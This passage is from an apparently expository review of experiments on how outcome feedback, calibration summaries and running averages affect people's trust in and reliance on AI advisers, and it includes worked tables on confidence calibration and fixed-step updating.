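| Predictions that got worse | 21% | 23% |
| Average change in error when they got worse | +62.3% | +71.7% |
| Change in error over all predictions | −14.6% | −18.5% |

With feedback, participants' predictions improved more when the AI's advice was good and worsened more when it was bad, but the share of predictions that improved was the same as without feedback. Participants seem to have learned to follow the AI more closely in general, but not when to follow it. This still helped on average because the AI was more accurate than they were. If the AI had been less accurate, the same increase in trust would have made their predictions worse on average.

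Ahn and colleagues also looked at what happened after participants followed the AI and ended up with a worse prediction. In the groups with feedback, participants gave the AI's next prediction less weight, and their next error tended to be larger. The groups without feedback showed no sign of this drop in trust. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the overall rise in trust was an average of increases and decreases.

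The experiments found no sign that feedback worked better with explanations than without them. This counts against the pattern in Berger and colleagues' comparison, but the experiments used only one task with two kinds of chart, and the ranges do not rule out a modest interaction. Ten scored couples may also be too few for anyone to learn which explanations to believe.

These results concern overall trust and the accuracy of assisted predictions. The AI stated probabilities, but Ahn and colleagues didn't test whether participants had learned how often couples wanted a second date when the AI gave them, say, a 70% chance.

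### Does trust follow the AI's record?

People trusted the speed-dating AI less than they should have, so any increase in trust looked like an improvement. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied how good the AI was. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a billiard ball or a copy of the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation.

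The first four conversations gave the AI a track record. In these, a "helpful" AI always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. Some experiments also included a "mixed" AI that was right twice. In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against the participant's original answer, and Jones and colleagues recorded whether the participant switched. In the conditions with feedback, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

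In the third experiment, which was the main test, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Some students had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint stating the AI's answer. The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students and took place at different times, one with feedback and one without.

| Experiment and form of advice | Feedback? | Switched to the helpful AI's answer | Switched to the unhelpful AI's answer |
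|---|---|---|---|
| First, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Third, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Third, one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

People relied much more on the helpful AI than on the unhelpful one, but only when they got feedback. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the gap between 48% and 38% could be chance). Feedback had a similar effect on bare hints, so people could apparently use the AI's record without a conversation to build trust.

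Four cases were enough because the contrast was extreme. An ideal statistician with no initial opinion would estimate the AI's accuracy at 83% after four right answers and at 17% after four wrong ones. Four cases would be too few to distinguish 90% accuracy from 75%.

The switching rates don't measure the quality of decisions. In the third experiment, the last question was always the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI therefore argued for a wrong answer even if it had been helpful before, and everyone who switched made a mistake. Among participants who had conversations, feedback cut these mistakes from 48% to 21% with the unhelpful AI but raised them from 38% to 67% with the helpful one. Averaged over the two AIs, they finished with the wrong answer 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without.

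Feedback can still be useful. It is sensible to give more weight to an AI with a perfect record, but the last question was designed to mislead people who did. The first four conversations better reflect ordinary use, because the AI's past accuracy did predict whether its next answer would be right. In the first experiment, when the helpful AI disagreed with participants, it persuaded 80% of them in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The unhelpful AI's rate fell from 56% to 35%. Both changes mean more right answers. The rates did not diverge in this way in the second experiment, where nobody got feedback. The trends in the third experiment were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

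The feedback also left many participants trusting the AI too much. In the first experiment, 61% of those who had seen the AI fail four times out of four still switched to its answer on the last question, which they felt unsure about. They knew that it was unreliable. When Jones and colleagues asked whether they would follow its advice in a real situation, their average rating was 2.5 out of 7.

People who got no feedback also noticed some of the AI's errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, an AI that disagreed with them persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But rejecting a false answer didn't make them warier of the AI in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI is unreliable.

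This result is less encouraging than Pescetelli and Yeung's, whose participants learned something about human advisers without feedback by comparing the advice with their own answers. Jones and colleagues removed that clue by having every AI agree with the participant in two of the first four conversations and disagree in the other two, whatever its accuracy. In ordinary use, people who know something about a subject would have more evidence of an AI's accuracy.

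In a fourth experiment, which used paid online participants and OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of the older GPT-4.5, everyone got feedback. In the last conversation, a helpful AI persuaded 90% of participants and a mixed one persuaded 55%. Trust was already high in the first conversation, when the AI had no record but persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in an AI through feedback, whereas Ahn and colleagues' participants gained it. The two findings are compatible if feedback moves trust towards the level justified by the AI's record. People may also have trusted Jones and colleagues' AI so readily at first because it argued its case, while the speed-dating AI gave only a number.

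All four experiments measured how much participants relied on the AI overall. The AI gave no confidence scores, so participants could learn only whether to trust it in general.

### Users' confidence in their own answers

Users also need a realistic view of their own accuracy, and an AI's confidence scores can distort that view. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people use details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again, and stated their confidence each time. In the middle stage, they made their own prediction before seeing the AI's prediction and confidence score. Half of them got feedback after every case in all three stages.

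The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants were right only about 64% of the time on their own, and this didn't change from stage to stage. But their confidence drifted towards the AI's average, upwards for some people and downwards for others. Without feedback, the gap between a participant's average confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.53 standard deviations when the AI was introduced, and most of this shift remained after the AI was removed. With feedback, the gap shrank by 0.32 standard deviations, and in the last stage it was no longer reliably different from where it had started.

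This benefit of feedback was small. The difference between the two patterns accounted for about 1.4% of the variation that the experiment's other factors did not explain (partial η² = 0.014, *p* = 0.024). When the AI acted as an adviser, participants also stated their confidence in the final decision after seeing its advice. That confidence was even closer to the AI's average, and feedback did not reliably affect it.

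Feedback probably reduces the drift by reminding people how often they are wrong. Someone who is right 64% of the time but has come to feel 80% sure sees little reason to defer to an AI that is right 80% of the time. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its average confidence made their calibration worse. Among participants who had the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration rejected more of its correct answers and made somewhat less accurate final decisions.

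Those last results are correlations, however. The drift is the distance between two averages, not a measure of calibration or team accuracy, and a smaller drift is an improvement only for people whose own accuracy is far from the AI's confidence. The groups with feedback had also seen 40 outcomes before they worked with the AI, so they may have started the middle stage with a firmer idea of their own ability.

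The experiment didn't test whether participants could correct the AI's confidence scores either, since the scores were accurate on average and needed little correction. Testing that would require an AI with misleading scores and a comparison group without feedback. The 2024 city experiment had both, but its participants also read a statement about the direction of the AI's error, so it can't show how much they learned from the outcomes.

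## How do users respond to summaries of the AI's record?

The city-photograph study by Li and colleagues, since retitled *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*, consisted of two experiments with 126 people each. The AI's accuracy was 70% in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Individual confidence scores stayed within 15 percentage points of the average. Participants practised on ten photographs, answered questions about the AI, and then judged 30 more photographs without feedback. For each photograph, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it.

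In the first experiment, participants received no feedback on the practice photographs. In the second, participants received a label describing the AI's calibration, feedback on whether their practice decisions were correct, and a final accuracy report.

| AI's average confidence | Support | Recognised the miscalibration | Advice adopted | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy (points) |
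|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% | No | – | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 70% | Yes | – | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80% | No | 26% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 80% | Yes | 74% | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

(The reliance rates can't be shares of all the AI's wrong or right answers, because someone who rejected 80% of its right answers would have ended up less accurate than they began. They are still useful for comparing groups.)

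Without support, most people thought that the overconfident and underconfident AIs were both well calibrated. Support made people using the overconfident AI more cautious in general, but didn't clearly improve their accuracy. With support, most people using the underconfident AI knew that its confidence scores were too low, but they didn't reliably follow its advice more often.

The results with the calibrated AI suggest how much a good correction could have achieved. If the AIs' scores differed only by a constant ten points, anyone who subtracted ten from the overconfident AI's scores would have had the same information as the group with the calibrated AI. With support, the calibrated AI's group gained 12.5 points and the overconfident AI's group gained 8.0, so the second group still missed much of the possible benefit. But the groups had only 42 people each, and the change from 7.2 to 8.0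 has a 95% range of roughly −2.4 to +4.0 points, so the support might have closed most of the gap or widened it.

### Why the bundle can't show which part worked

Any part of the support, alone or combined with other parts, could have caused the changes. Differences between the two samples could also have contributed, because Li and colleagues ran the experiments one after the other and did not randomly assign people to receive support or not. They did randomly assign people to an AI within each experiment, so there is stronger evidence that misleading confidence scores reduced the benefit of the AI's help in both experiments.

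Many people may have recognised the miscalibration only because they remembered the label. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on a page that told them, for example, that their AI was overconfident, and tick a box to confirm that they had understood. After the ten practice photographs, they answered a survey question about whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. About a quarter of those with a miscalibrated AI still answered incorrectly.

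Participants could have learned very little about a ten-point error from the practice outcomes, because even a perfectly calibrated AI that always gave 80% confidence would get seven or fewer out of ten right about 32% of the time. The final report was more useful because it gave the AI's accuracy as a number, but participants had to remember the AI's average confidence to compare the two.

Measuring the effect of each part separately would require a group for every combination of label, verdicts and final report, including a group with none of them. That is eight groups for each of the three AIs, or 24 in total. With 42 people per group, the experiment would need about 1,000 people. A smaller experiment could compare people who see only the label with people who see only the verdicts and final report.

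It is also unclear why people who knew that the AI was overconfident rejected more of its correct advice. One possible reason is the label's wording, which described an AI that claimed 90% confidence but was right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points rather than the actual ten. Participants were right about 65% of the time on their own. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a typical confidence score of 80% would read it as 60% and prefer their own answer, while someone who subtracted ten would read it as 70% and prefer the AI's.

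This can't explain the results for the underconfident AI, since the same mistake there would have made people trust it too much. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI's confidence much as they judge a colleague's, and take overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill. The trust ratings fit this idea. Average trust in the AI's predictions was lower with support, at 4.4 instead of 5.2 for the overconfident AI and 4.4 instead of 5.0 for the underconfident one, although support didn't change the accuracy of either. Trust in the calibrated AI hardly differed, so people seem to have trusted the predictions less because the confidence scores were wrong.

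### Summaries of overall accuracy

Telling users that an AI makes fewer mistakes than they do doesn't always persuade them to rely on it. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs of terrain, each shown for three-quarters of a second. The students answered before seeing an automated aid's verdict on each photograph. At the end, the experimenters told some students how many errors they and the aid had made.

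The students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly selected trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment, where the aid had made half as many errors as the students, 67% ignored it.

A student who was wrong on 20% of the photographs would gain only one more correct answer in ten, or 50 cents, by choosing an aid that was wrong on 10%. Students also had to choose one source for all ten trials, so they couldn't judge the easy photographs themselves and leave the hard ones to the aid. In one experiment, 23% explained that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. Many of the others must have had different reasons, so a more accurate picture of the aid might not have changed their choice.

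A running comparison of the AI's results with the user's own can increase trust without clearly changing behaviour. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) asked people to manage a bread shop, deciding each day how many loaves to order without knowing the demand. For 30 of the rounds, an AI recommended a quantity after they had made their own estimate. One group of 127 people saw the AI's total earnings next to their own throughout, while another group of 95 got the same recommendations without that display.

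The group with the running totals rated their trust in the AI at 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 in the other group. But they followed its recommendation only slightly more often, in 48% of rounds compared with 45%. That difference could easily be chance, since the 95% range runs from about 4 points lower to 10 points higher. Both groups would have earned more by following the AI more often, and across the whole experiment, participants could have earned about 10% more on average by always taking its advice.

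All the participants could also judge the AI by how sales turned out, so this was close to a test of adding a summary to outcomes. Altintas and colleagues think people wrongly judged the AI by how well each recommendation matched that day's demand, when its aim was to maximise long-run profit. A running total addresses this mistake directly. However, the researchers recruited the group with the totals about four months after the others, so this comparison wasn't fully randomised either.

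In the bread shop study, the AI gave no confidence scores, and in the study where students looked for soldiers, the students got only total error counts. Both summaries covered only overall performance, so users couldn't have learned from them when to follow the AI.

### Summaries split by type of case

Breaking accuracy down by type of case can reverse the conclusion a user would draw from an overall figure. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on whether people would use an algorithm only where it was better than they were. In the second and third, students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. They were correct about 95% of the time on the easy images and about 52% on the hard ones. The algorithm was correct 70% of the time on both, and students were told this in the instructions.

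With equal numbers of easy and hard images, such a student would be right 73.5% of the time, so an overall summary would give students reason to ignore the algorithm. But a student who used it for all the hard images and none of the easy ones would be right 82.5% of the time. The students could request its answer on any image after a one-second delay.

In the second experiment, with 162 students, half the groups got a summary after each block of 80 images. It showed their own accuracy on easy and hard images, how many times they had requested the algorithm, and a table of their results in earlier blocks. Students requested the algorithm far more often on hard images than on easy ones, with or without the summaries.

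The summaries had no reliable effect overall, but their effect depended on how the students had trained. Students who had practised on both kinds of image requested the algorithm 27% of the time with summaries and 21% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had practised only on easy images requested it less often with summaries, 15% of the time compared with 24%. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students used the summaries to follow their own progress on the hard images instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm. Seeing a history of their own results may encourage users to keep practising when they would do better to take advice.

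In the third experiment, with 65 students, Liang and colleagues added the algorithm's accuracy on easy and hard images to every summary. Half the students also got a hint to use the algorithm for all the hard images, and were told after each block how much better or worse they would have done that way. These students requested the algorithm on 56% of the hard images, compared with 47% for those without the hint, a difference that again could be chance. Across both groups, students averaged 64% accuracy on hard images, about two-thirds of the way from the 52% they had achieved in practice to the 70% they could have achieved by always following the algorithm.

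Students in the third experiment also requested the algorithm on 11–17% of the easy images, where they hardly needed it. Liang and colleagues think some of them were checking its accuracy on images whose answers they knew. Everyone in this experiment got summaries, and the rewards differed from those in the second experiment, so the results don't show how much the algorithm's scores added.

These summaries were split by image difficulty, and the algorithm gave no confidence scores. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a calibration summary. They showed 272 people an AI's answers and asked them whether individuals in US census data earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence in that answer, or its accuracy for similar individuals.

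Behzad and colleagues grouped people with similar characteristics using a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. They trained the tree on the AI's right and wrong answers, and each final branch formed one group. Next to each answer, participants saw the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for the relevant group, such as 82.5%. After each of the 40 decisions, everyone also learned whether they had been right.

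| Information shown with the task | Average share right |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

Only the groups that saw a confidence score or a breakdown of the AI's accuracy by type of case did reliably better than people without the AI. They also did two or three points better than the group that saw its overall accuracy, but that lead is less certain. The breakdown helped about as much as the confidence score, and the one-point difference between them could easily be chance. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answers, both groups followed its wrong answers less often when the number beside them was low and more often when it was high, so both were misled when the AI failed on a case that looked safe.

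The experiments therefore differ in whose record people saw and how they saw it broken down:

| Experiment | Whose record | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AI and user | None, but a label gave the direction of the miscalibration |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Aid and user | None |
| Altintas and colleagues | AI and user | None |
| Liang and colleagues, second experiment | User | Easy and hard images |
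| Liang and colleagues, third experiment | Algorithm and user | Easy and hard images |
| Behzad and colleagues | AI | Similar individuals, in one group |

None of the experiments described so far gave AI users a table of how often the AI was right at each confidence level. The case for calibration summaries therefore depends on studies of people judging their own answers, such as Benson and Önkal's forecasters.

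### Building a usable calibration summary

The table below expands the running example's five-row table with a corrected reading, a range for the true rate, and the record of a user working alone. For simplicity, this user is right 70% of the time at every confidence level.

| When the AI says | It was right | Read this as about | True rate is probably between | You were right alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
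| 50% | 9 of 20 | 45% | 25% and 65% | 14 of 20 |
| 60% | 11 of 20 | 55% | 35% and 75% | 14 of 20 |
| 70% | 12 of 20 | 60% | 40% and 80% | 14 of 20 |
| 80% | 13 of 20 | 65% | 45% and 80% | 14 of 20 |
| 90% | 15 of 20 | 75% | 55% and 90% | 14 of 20 |

The 95% ranges assume no prior opinion about the AI and are rounded to the nearest five points. A heading should identify the cases the table covers, for example "your last 100 cases with the current version".

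A percentage alone doesn't show how many cases it is based on. Three right answers out of four and 75 out of 100 both give 75%, but the first is compatible with a true rate from 28% to 95%, and the second with 66% to 82%. Counts let users see the difference in evidence, but users may not know how much a result from four cases can vary by chance, which the range shows.

The ranges in the table overlap heavily, so a user might decide that the record is useless. After 100 cases, that reaction is partly justified, but the true rate is still more likely to be near the middle of a range than near either end. Grouping the AI's confidence levels into wider bands would narrow the ranges.

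Users may need an explanation of why an AI's score varies from one summary to the next. In Liang and colleagues' third experiment, each summary covered a block of 40 hard images, so an algorithm with a true accuracy of 70% would usually score between about 56% and 84%. The researchers added a page that used coin tosses to explain this variation. Every student saw the page, so its effect is unknown, but without it a student could easily have taken a low score in one block as a sign that the stated 70% was false.

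The third column gives users the corrected reading. Stanciu and Fiser's participants, on average, failed to make such a correction for themselves. In the running example, Guthrie and Franck's smooth curve gives the same readings as the raw shares once both are rounded to the nearest five. With less data, the curve would give steadier readings, but the designer should keep the raw counts visible so that users can see where the curve differs from them.

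A table like this could also prevent the loss of trust that Li and colleagues found. They recommend making the difference between an AI's confidence and its accuracy clearer, perhaps with a visual display. A row that reads "confidence 80%, accuracy 70%" shows that the AI is overconfident but that its answer may still be better than the user's. None of these experiments tested whether users would interpret the row this way.

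Users may misjudge their own accuracy, especially if their self-confidence drifts towards the AI's confidence, as it did in the income experiment by Li and colleagues. To measure a user's accuracy fairly, the system has to record their answer before showing the AI's, which takes extra time.

The comparison can also look more conclusive than it is. At 90% confidence, the AI was right 15 times and the user 14 times. Suppose both were right in 11 cases and both wrong in two. Then the AI alone was right in four cases and the user alone in three. If each question had two possible answers, the user and the AI disagreed only in these seven cases, so it didn't matter whom the user followed in the others. A summary could include this result: "When you disagreed at 90%, the AI was right four times and you were right three times." This is more useful for deciding whom to follow than two accuracy figures,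 but seven cases are far too few to settle the question.

**Frequencies, percentages and graphs.** Behzad and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle with probabilities and make errors such as the base-rate fallacy, in which they neglect how common something is to begin with. Readers of a calibration table can make a related mistake by confusing the share of 90% answers that were right with the share of right answers that were given at 90%. The first is 75% (15 of 20) and the second is 25% (15 of 60). A bare percentage doesn't show which group it refers to, while "of 20 answers given at 90%, 15 were right" does. Frequencies also avoid putting two percentages with different meanings, here 90% confidence and 75% accuracy, next to each other.

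A graph makes an overall pattern, such as a line flatter than the diagonal, easier to see. A table is more convenient for looking up one score. Neither Lichtenstein and Fischhoff nor Benson and Önkal compared a graph with a table of the same results, so their experiments don't show which format people learn from better.

The reworked table has 25 cells, and more detail can distract people from the part that matters. Thomas and Sadacca's image interpreters gave less accurate confidence ratings when they received their marked answers along with a summary sheet. A system could keep the full table on a separate page and show only the relevant row with each answer, as Behzad and colleagues did with accuracy for similar individuals. The user would see something like "90% confident; right in 15 of its last 20 answers at this level" and wouldn't have to remember the table.

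**Recent or full history.** A long history gives a narrower range for the AI's accuracy but can hide the effect of an update. If an AI with 180 right answers out of 200 gets only 12 of the next 20 right after an update, its full record is still 87% correct. The running totals in the bread shop can hide a later decline in the same way if the early lead is large. If each version has its own table, users can still see the old table until the new one has enough cases. If the developer doesn't announce updates, the designer can show the recent and full records side by side, but the two will often differ by chance.

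A summary can cover only the user's own cases or pool cases from all users. Pooling quickly gives large counts, but the AI may be less accurate on one person's cases than on average. A doctor who sees mostly unusual patients would learn too little from a hospital-wide table. The designer can combine the two records by using the pooled one as a starting estimate. Suppose that, when the AI is 90% confident, it is right 80% of the time across all users and on 15 of this user's 20 cases. If the pooled record counts as much as 20 of the user's own cases, it adds 16 right answers to the user's 15, which gives 31 of 40, or about 78%. As the user's own record grows, it outweighs the pooled one. The pooled record should get more weight if the AI's accuracy varies little from user to user.

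The summary should only include cases the AI didn't see in training. The income AI in Behzad and colleagues' experiment was right 90% of the time on its training data but 80% on new cases. A calibration summary computed from the training data would have overstated the accuracy users would see by ten percentage points.

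## Can feedback after every case make users overreact to chance?

Outcome feedback shows users good and bad luck as it happens. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and this never changes. On average, one in five of these answers will be wrong, and any ten have a 27% chance of including two wrong ones in a row. A user whose trust drops sharply after each error will keep reacting to changes in accuracy that haven't happened.

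### Why a fixed step never settles

Let *v* be the user's reading of "90%", and let *g* be 1 if the AI's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A simple learner moves the reading a fixed fraction α of the way towards each outcome:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \alpha\,(g - v)$$

This rule is a special case of those that Lauand, Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2023) study for machine learning in *The case for and against fixed step-size*. They write the general form as θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + α*f*(θₙ, Φₙ₊₁), where θ is the current estimate, Φ is the new random data and *f* gives the direction of the correction. Here *f* is *g* − *v*. The rule that Li and Steyvers fitted to AI users also has constant step sizes, although it works on log-odds.

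The next table follows three users through ten answers, eight of them right. All three start with the correct reading of 80%. One uses a fixed step of 0.1 and another uses a fixed step of 0.3. The third keeps a count and treats the starting 80% as coming from ten earlier answers.

| Answer | Outcome | Step of 0.1 | Step of 0.3 | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | Right | 82% | 86% | 82% |
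| 2 | Right | 84% | 90% | 83% |
| 3 | Right | 85% | 93% | 85% |
| 4 | Wrong | 77% | 65% | 79% |
| 5 | Wrong | 69% | 46% | 73% |
| 6 | Right | 72% | 62% | 75% |
| 7 | Right | 75% | 73% | 76% |
| 8 | Right | 78% | 81% | 78% |
| 9 | Right | 80% | 87% | 79% |
| 10 | Right | 82% | 91% | 80% |

With a step of 0.3, the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy drops from 93% to 46% in two answers and ends at 91%, although the AI hasn't changed. Suppose these users are right 70% of the time on their own and follow the AI only when they think it is more accurate than they are. The user with the large step then rejects answers 5, 6 and 7, the user with the small step rejects only answer 6, and the user who counts follows the AI throughout.

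The estimate of a user who counts also becomes steadier over time. After 100 answers with 80 right, two more errors lower it only to 78%. For a user who updates by a fixed step, the same two errors would lower an estimate of 80% to 65% with a step of 0.1 and to 39% with a step of 0.3, however long the user has been learning.

To see how much the reading fluctuates in the long run, subtract the true accuracy *p* from both sides of the rule:

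$$v_{\text{new}} - p = (1-\alpha)(v-p) + \alpha\,(g-p)$$

The old error shrinks by a factor of 1 − α, and the new outcome adds some fresh noise. These two parts are independent, so their variances add. Once the fluctuations have reached their usual size, the variance *V* is the same before and after each update, which gives *V* = (1 − α)²*V* + α²*p*(1 − *p*), or

$$V = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\;p(1-p)$$

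A share counted over *n* answers has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so the learner's estimate is as noisy as a share counted over only (2 − α)/α answers.

| Step | Answers needed to halve an old error | Typical fluctuation around a true 80% | As noisy as a record of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 6 points | 39 answers |
| 0.1 | 7 | 9 points | 19 answers |
| 0.3 | 2 | 17 points | 6 answers |
| 0.5 | 1 | 23 points | 3 answers |

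A larger step corrects a mistaken first impression faster, but the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy keeps jumping around. For users who are right 70% of the time on their own, a step of 0.3 puts their estimate for this AI below 70% nearly 30% of the time. They then reject advice they should follow, which loses them about three right answers in every hundred cases at this confidence level. With a step of 0.1, they lose between one and two. An ideal statistician's sampling error shrinks as the record grows, but a fixed-step learner's doesn't. A misrecorded outcome also moves the estimate as much as a correctly recorded one.

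In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who worked with an AI revised their estimates only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied, and after most outcomes they did not revise them at all. The evidence that people overreact comes mainly from studies of which source they choose and how they respond to noisy results.

### Do people forgive an algorithm's errors less easily?

The best-known evidence that errors make people reluctant to use algorithms comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with almost 2,400 people in total. In three, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done, as a percentile of their class. In the other two, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

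In four of the studies, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see 10 or 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, the human's forecasts with the true results, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study was another person.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and the model did better for 610 of them. Even people who saw the model do better were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't seen its results, though in one of the four studies that difference could have been due to chance.

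Confidence ratings showed a similar asymmetry. In the first study, people who had watched only the model rated their confidence in it at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for people who had seen no forecasts. People who had seen their own mistakes rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 2.5, compared with 2.7 for people who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

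Some of this loss of confidence was justified. The experimenters had described the student model as sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts", but it missed the true percentile by 22 or 23 points on average. Guessing the 50th percentile for everyone would miss by about 25. It is reasonable to think less of such a model after seeing 15 forecasts, but a mistake to prefer a human who misses by 27. The airline studies are harder to explain this way, because the model's average error there was only about four places in the ranking, half the participants' error.

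The studies also don't isolate the effect of one error, because people saw a series of imperfect forecasts before they chose. The model gave no confidence scores, so participants couldn't learn to trust some of its forecasts more than others.

Field data suggest the opposite. Lin, Kim and Tong (2026), in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, analysed 221,000 insulin dosing decisions by patients who could use an algorithm or their own judgement. Patients increased their use of the algorithm after their own mistakes by more than they reduced it after the algorithm's mistakes.

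Lin and colleagues then found both patterns in a laboratory experiment. The asymmetry favoured humans when people made a single choice, as in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, but favoured the algorithm when people chose repeatedly, as the patients did. Lin and colleagues conclude that performance feedback isn't a fundamental cause of algorithm aversion and may increase the use of algorithms over repeated decisions.

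One possible reason is that people who choose only once can't change their minds. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants made one choice for all ten paid forecasts and got no more feedback while making them. A patient who stops using the algorithm after a bad dose can go back to it for the next one. Most AI users can also switch back and forth, so the insulin result is probably the better guide to how feedback affects them.

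Neither result shows how large a reaction would be justified. A patient's blood sugar also depends on food and exercise, so a well-chosen dose can turn out badly. Patients could overreact to both kinds of mistake and still react more strongly to their own.

### Streaks of right and wrong answers

People also look for patterns in the order of outcomes. Those who believe in a "hot hand" expect a streak of successes to continue, while those who commit the gambler's fallacy expect it to end. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested whether an AI's record triggers either belief. They preregistered their experiment, publishing their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 900 people and analysed 810 after excluding the fastest and slowest.

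Each participant saw the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. Depending on the group, the experimenters said the outcomes came from an AI predicting share prices, a human predicting share prices, or dice rolls that counted as successes above a hidden threshold. After each sequence, participants said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success.

The sequences came in matched pairs. In some pairs, every success in one sequence was a failure in the other, which tested the effect of the overall success rate. In other pairs, one sequence was the reverse of the other, with four successes in a row at the start of one and at the end of the other, for example. These pairs tested the effect of order, since both sequences contained the same number of successes.

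| Source | Change in share counting on success when most outcomes were successes | Change when successes came late instead of early |
|---|---|---|
| AI | +56 points | About 0 |
| Human | +61 points | About 0 |
| Dice | +30 points | −14 points |

People reacted much more strongly to the success rate of an AI or a human than to that of the dice. A simple comparison found no reliable difference between reactions to the AI and to humans, though a regression on all the individual decisions suggested a slightly stronger reaction to humans. Streaks had a clear effect only in the dice group, where people showed the gambler's fallacy. The regression also found a weak tendency toward this fallacy in the AI group, but no sign that people expected an AI's winning streak to continue.

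This is reassuring about streaks but limited evidence about updating after each case, because participants could see all eight outcomes at once and had no need to keep a running impression. A yes-or-no answer can also hide an effect of order. Take the sequence 1-0-1-0-1-1-1-1, where 1 is a success, and its reverse. A learner who starts at 50% and moves 30% of the way toward each outcome would put the chance of success at 86% after the first sequence and 66% after the second, but would predict success both times.

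Yes-or-no answers also can't show whether the reaction to the success rate was too strong. Predicting a random share's next move from five days of prices is close to guesswork, and random guessing would get at least five of eight predictions right 36% of the time. A slight lean towards "yes" would have been sensible, but the total effect looks large because so many participants changed their answer.

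The experiment also tested how people react to their own results. Many of the sequences had occurred more than once in the original records, sometimes followed by a success and sometimes by a failure. This allowed Herold and colleagues to give truthful feedback while arranging for some groups to get about 16 of 24 answers right and others about eight. Participants then chose an AI or a human as the source of one last sequence.

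In the AI group, 65% stayed with the AI after good results and 47% after bad ones. In the human group, 25% stayed with the human after good results and 12% after bad ones. Bad results had a similar effect on both groups, so there was no sign that people were less forgiving of the AI.

### Single scores and running averages

If single outcomes influence users too much, one remedy is to show an average instead. Lembregts, Schepers and De Keyser (2024), in *Is it as Bad as it Looks?*, tested this with ratings like those for drivers and products. The separate scores 5, 5 and 2 contain the same information as the running averages 5, 5 and 4. In nine experiments, people judged a generally good performer less harshly after one bad score if they saw the running average. They also gave a generally poor performer less credit for one good score.

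The averages seem to work partly by misleading people. In an interview with Soykoth and Pahuja in *The Psychology of Feedback Design*, one of the researchers described a product with five ratings, an average of 4.2 and four ratings of 5. The missing rating must be 1, because the five add up to 21, but many participants guessed 2 or 3. They were calmer about the bad score because they thought it was higher than it was.

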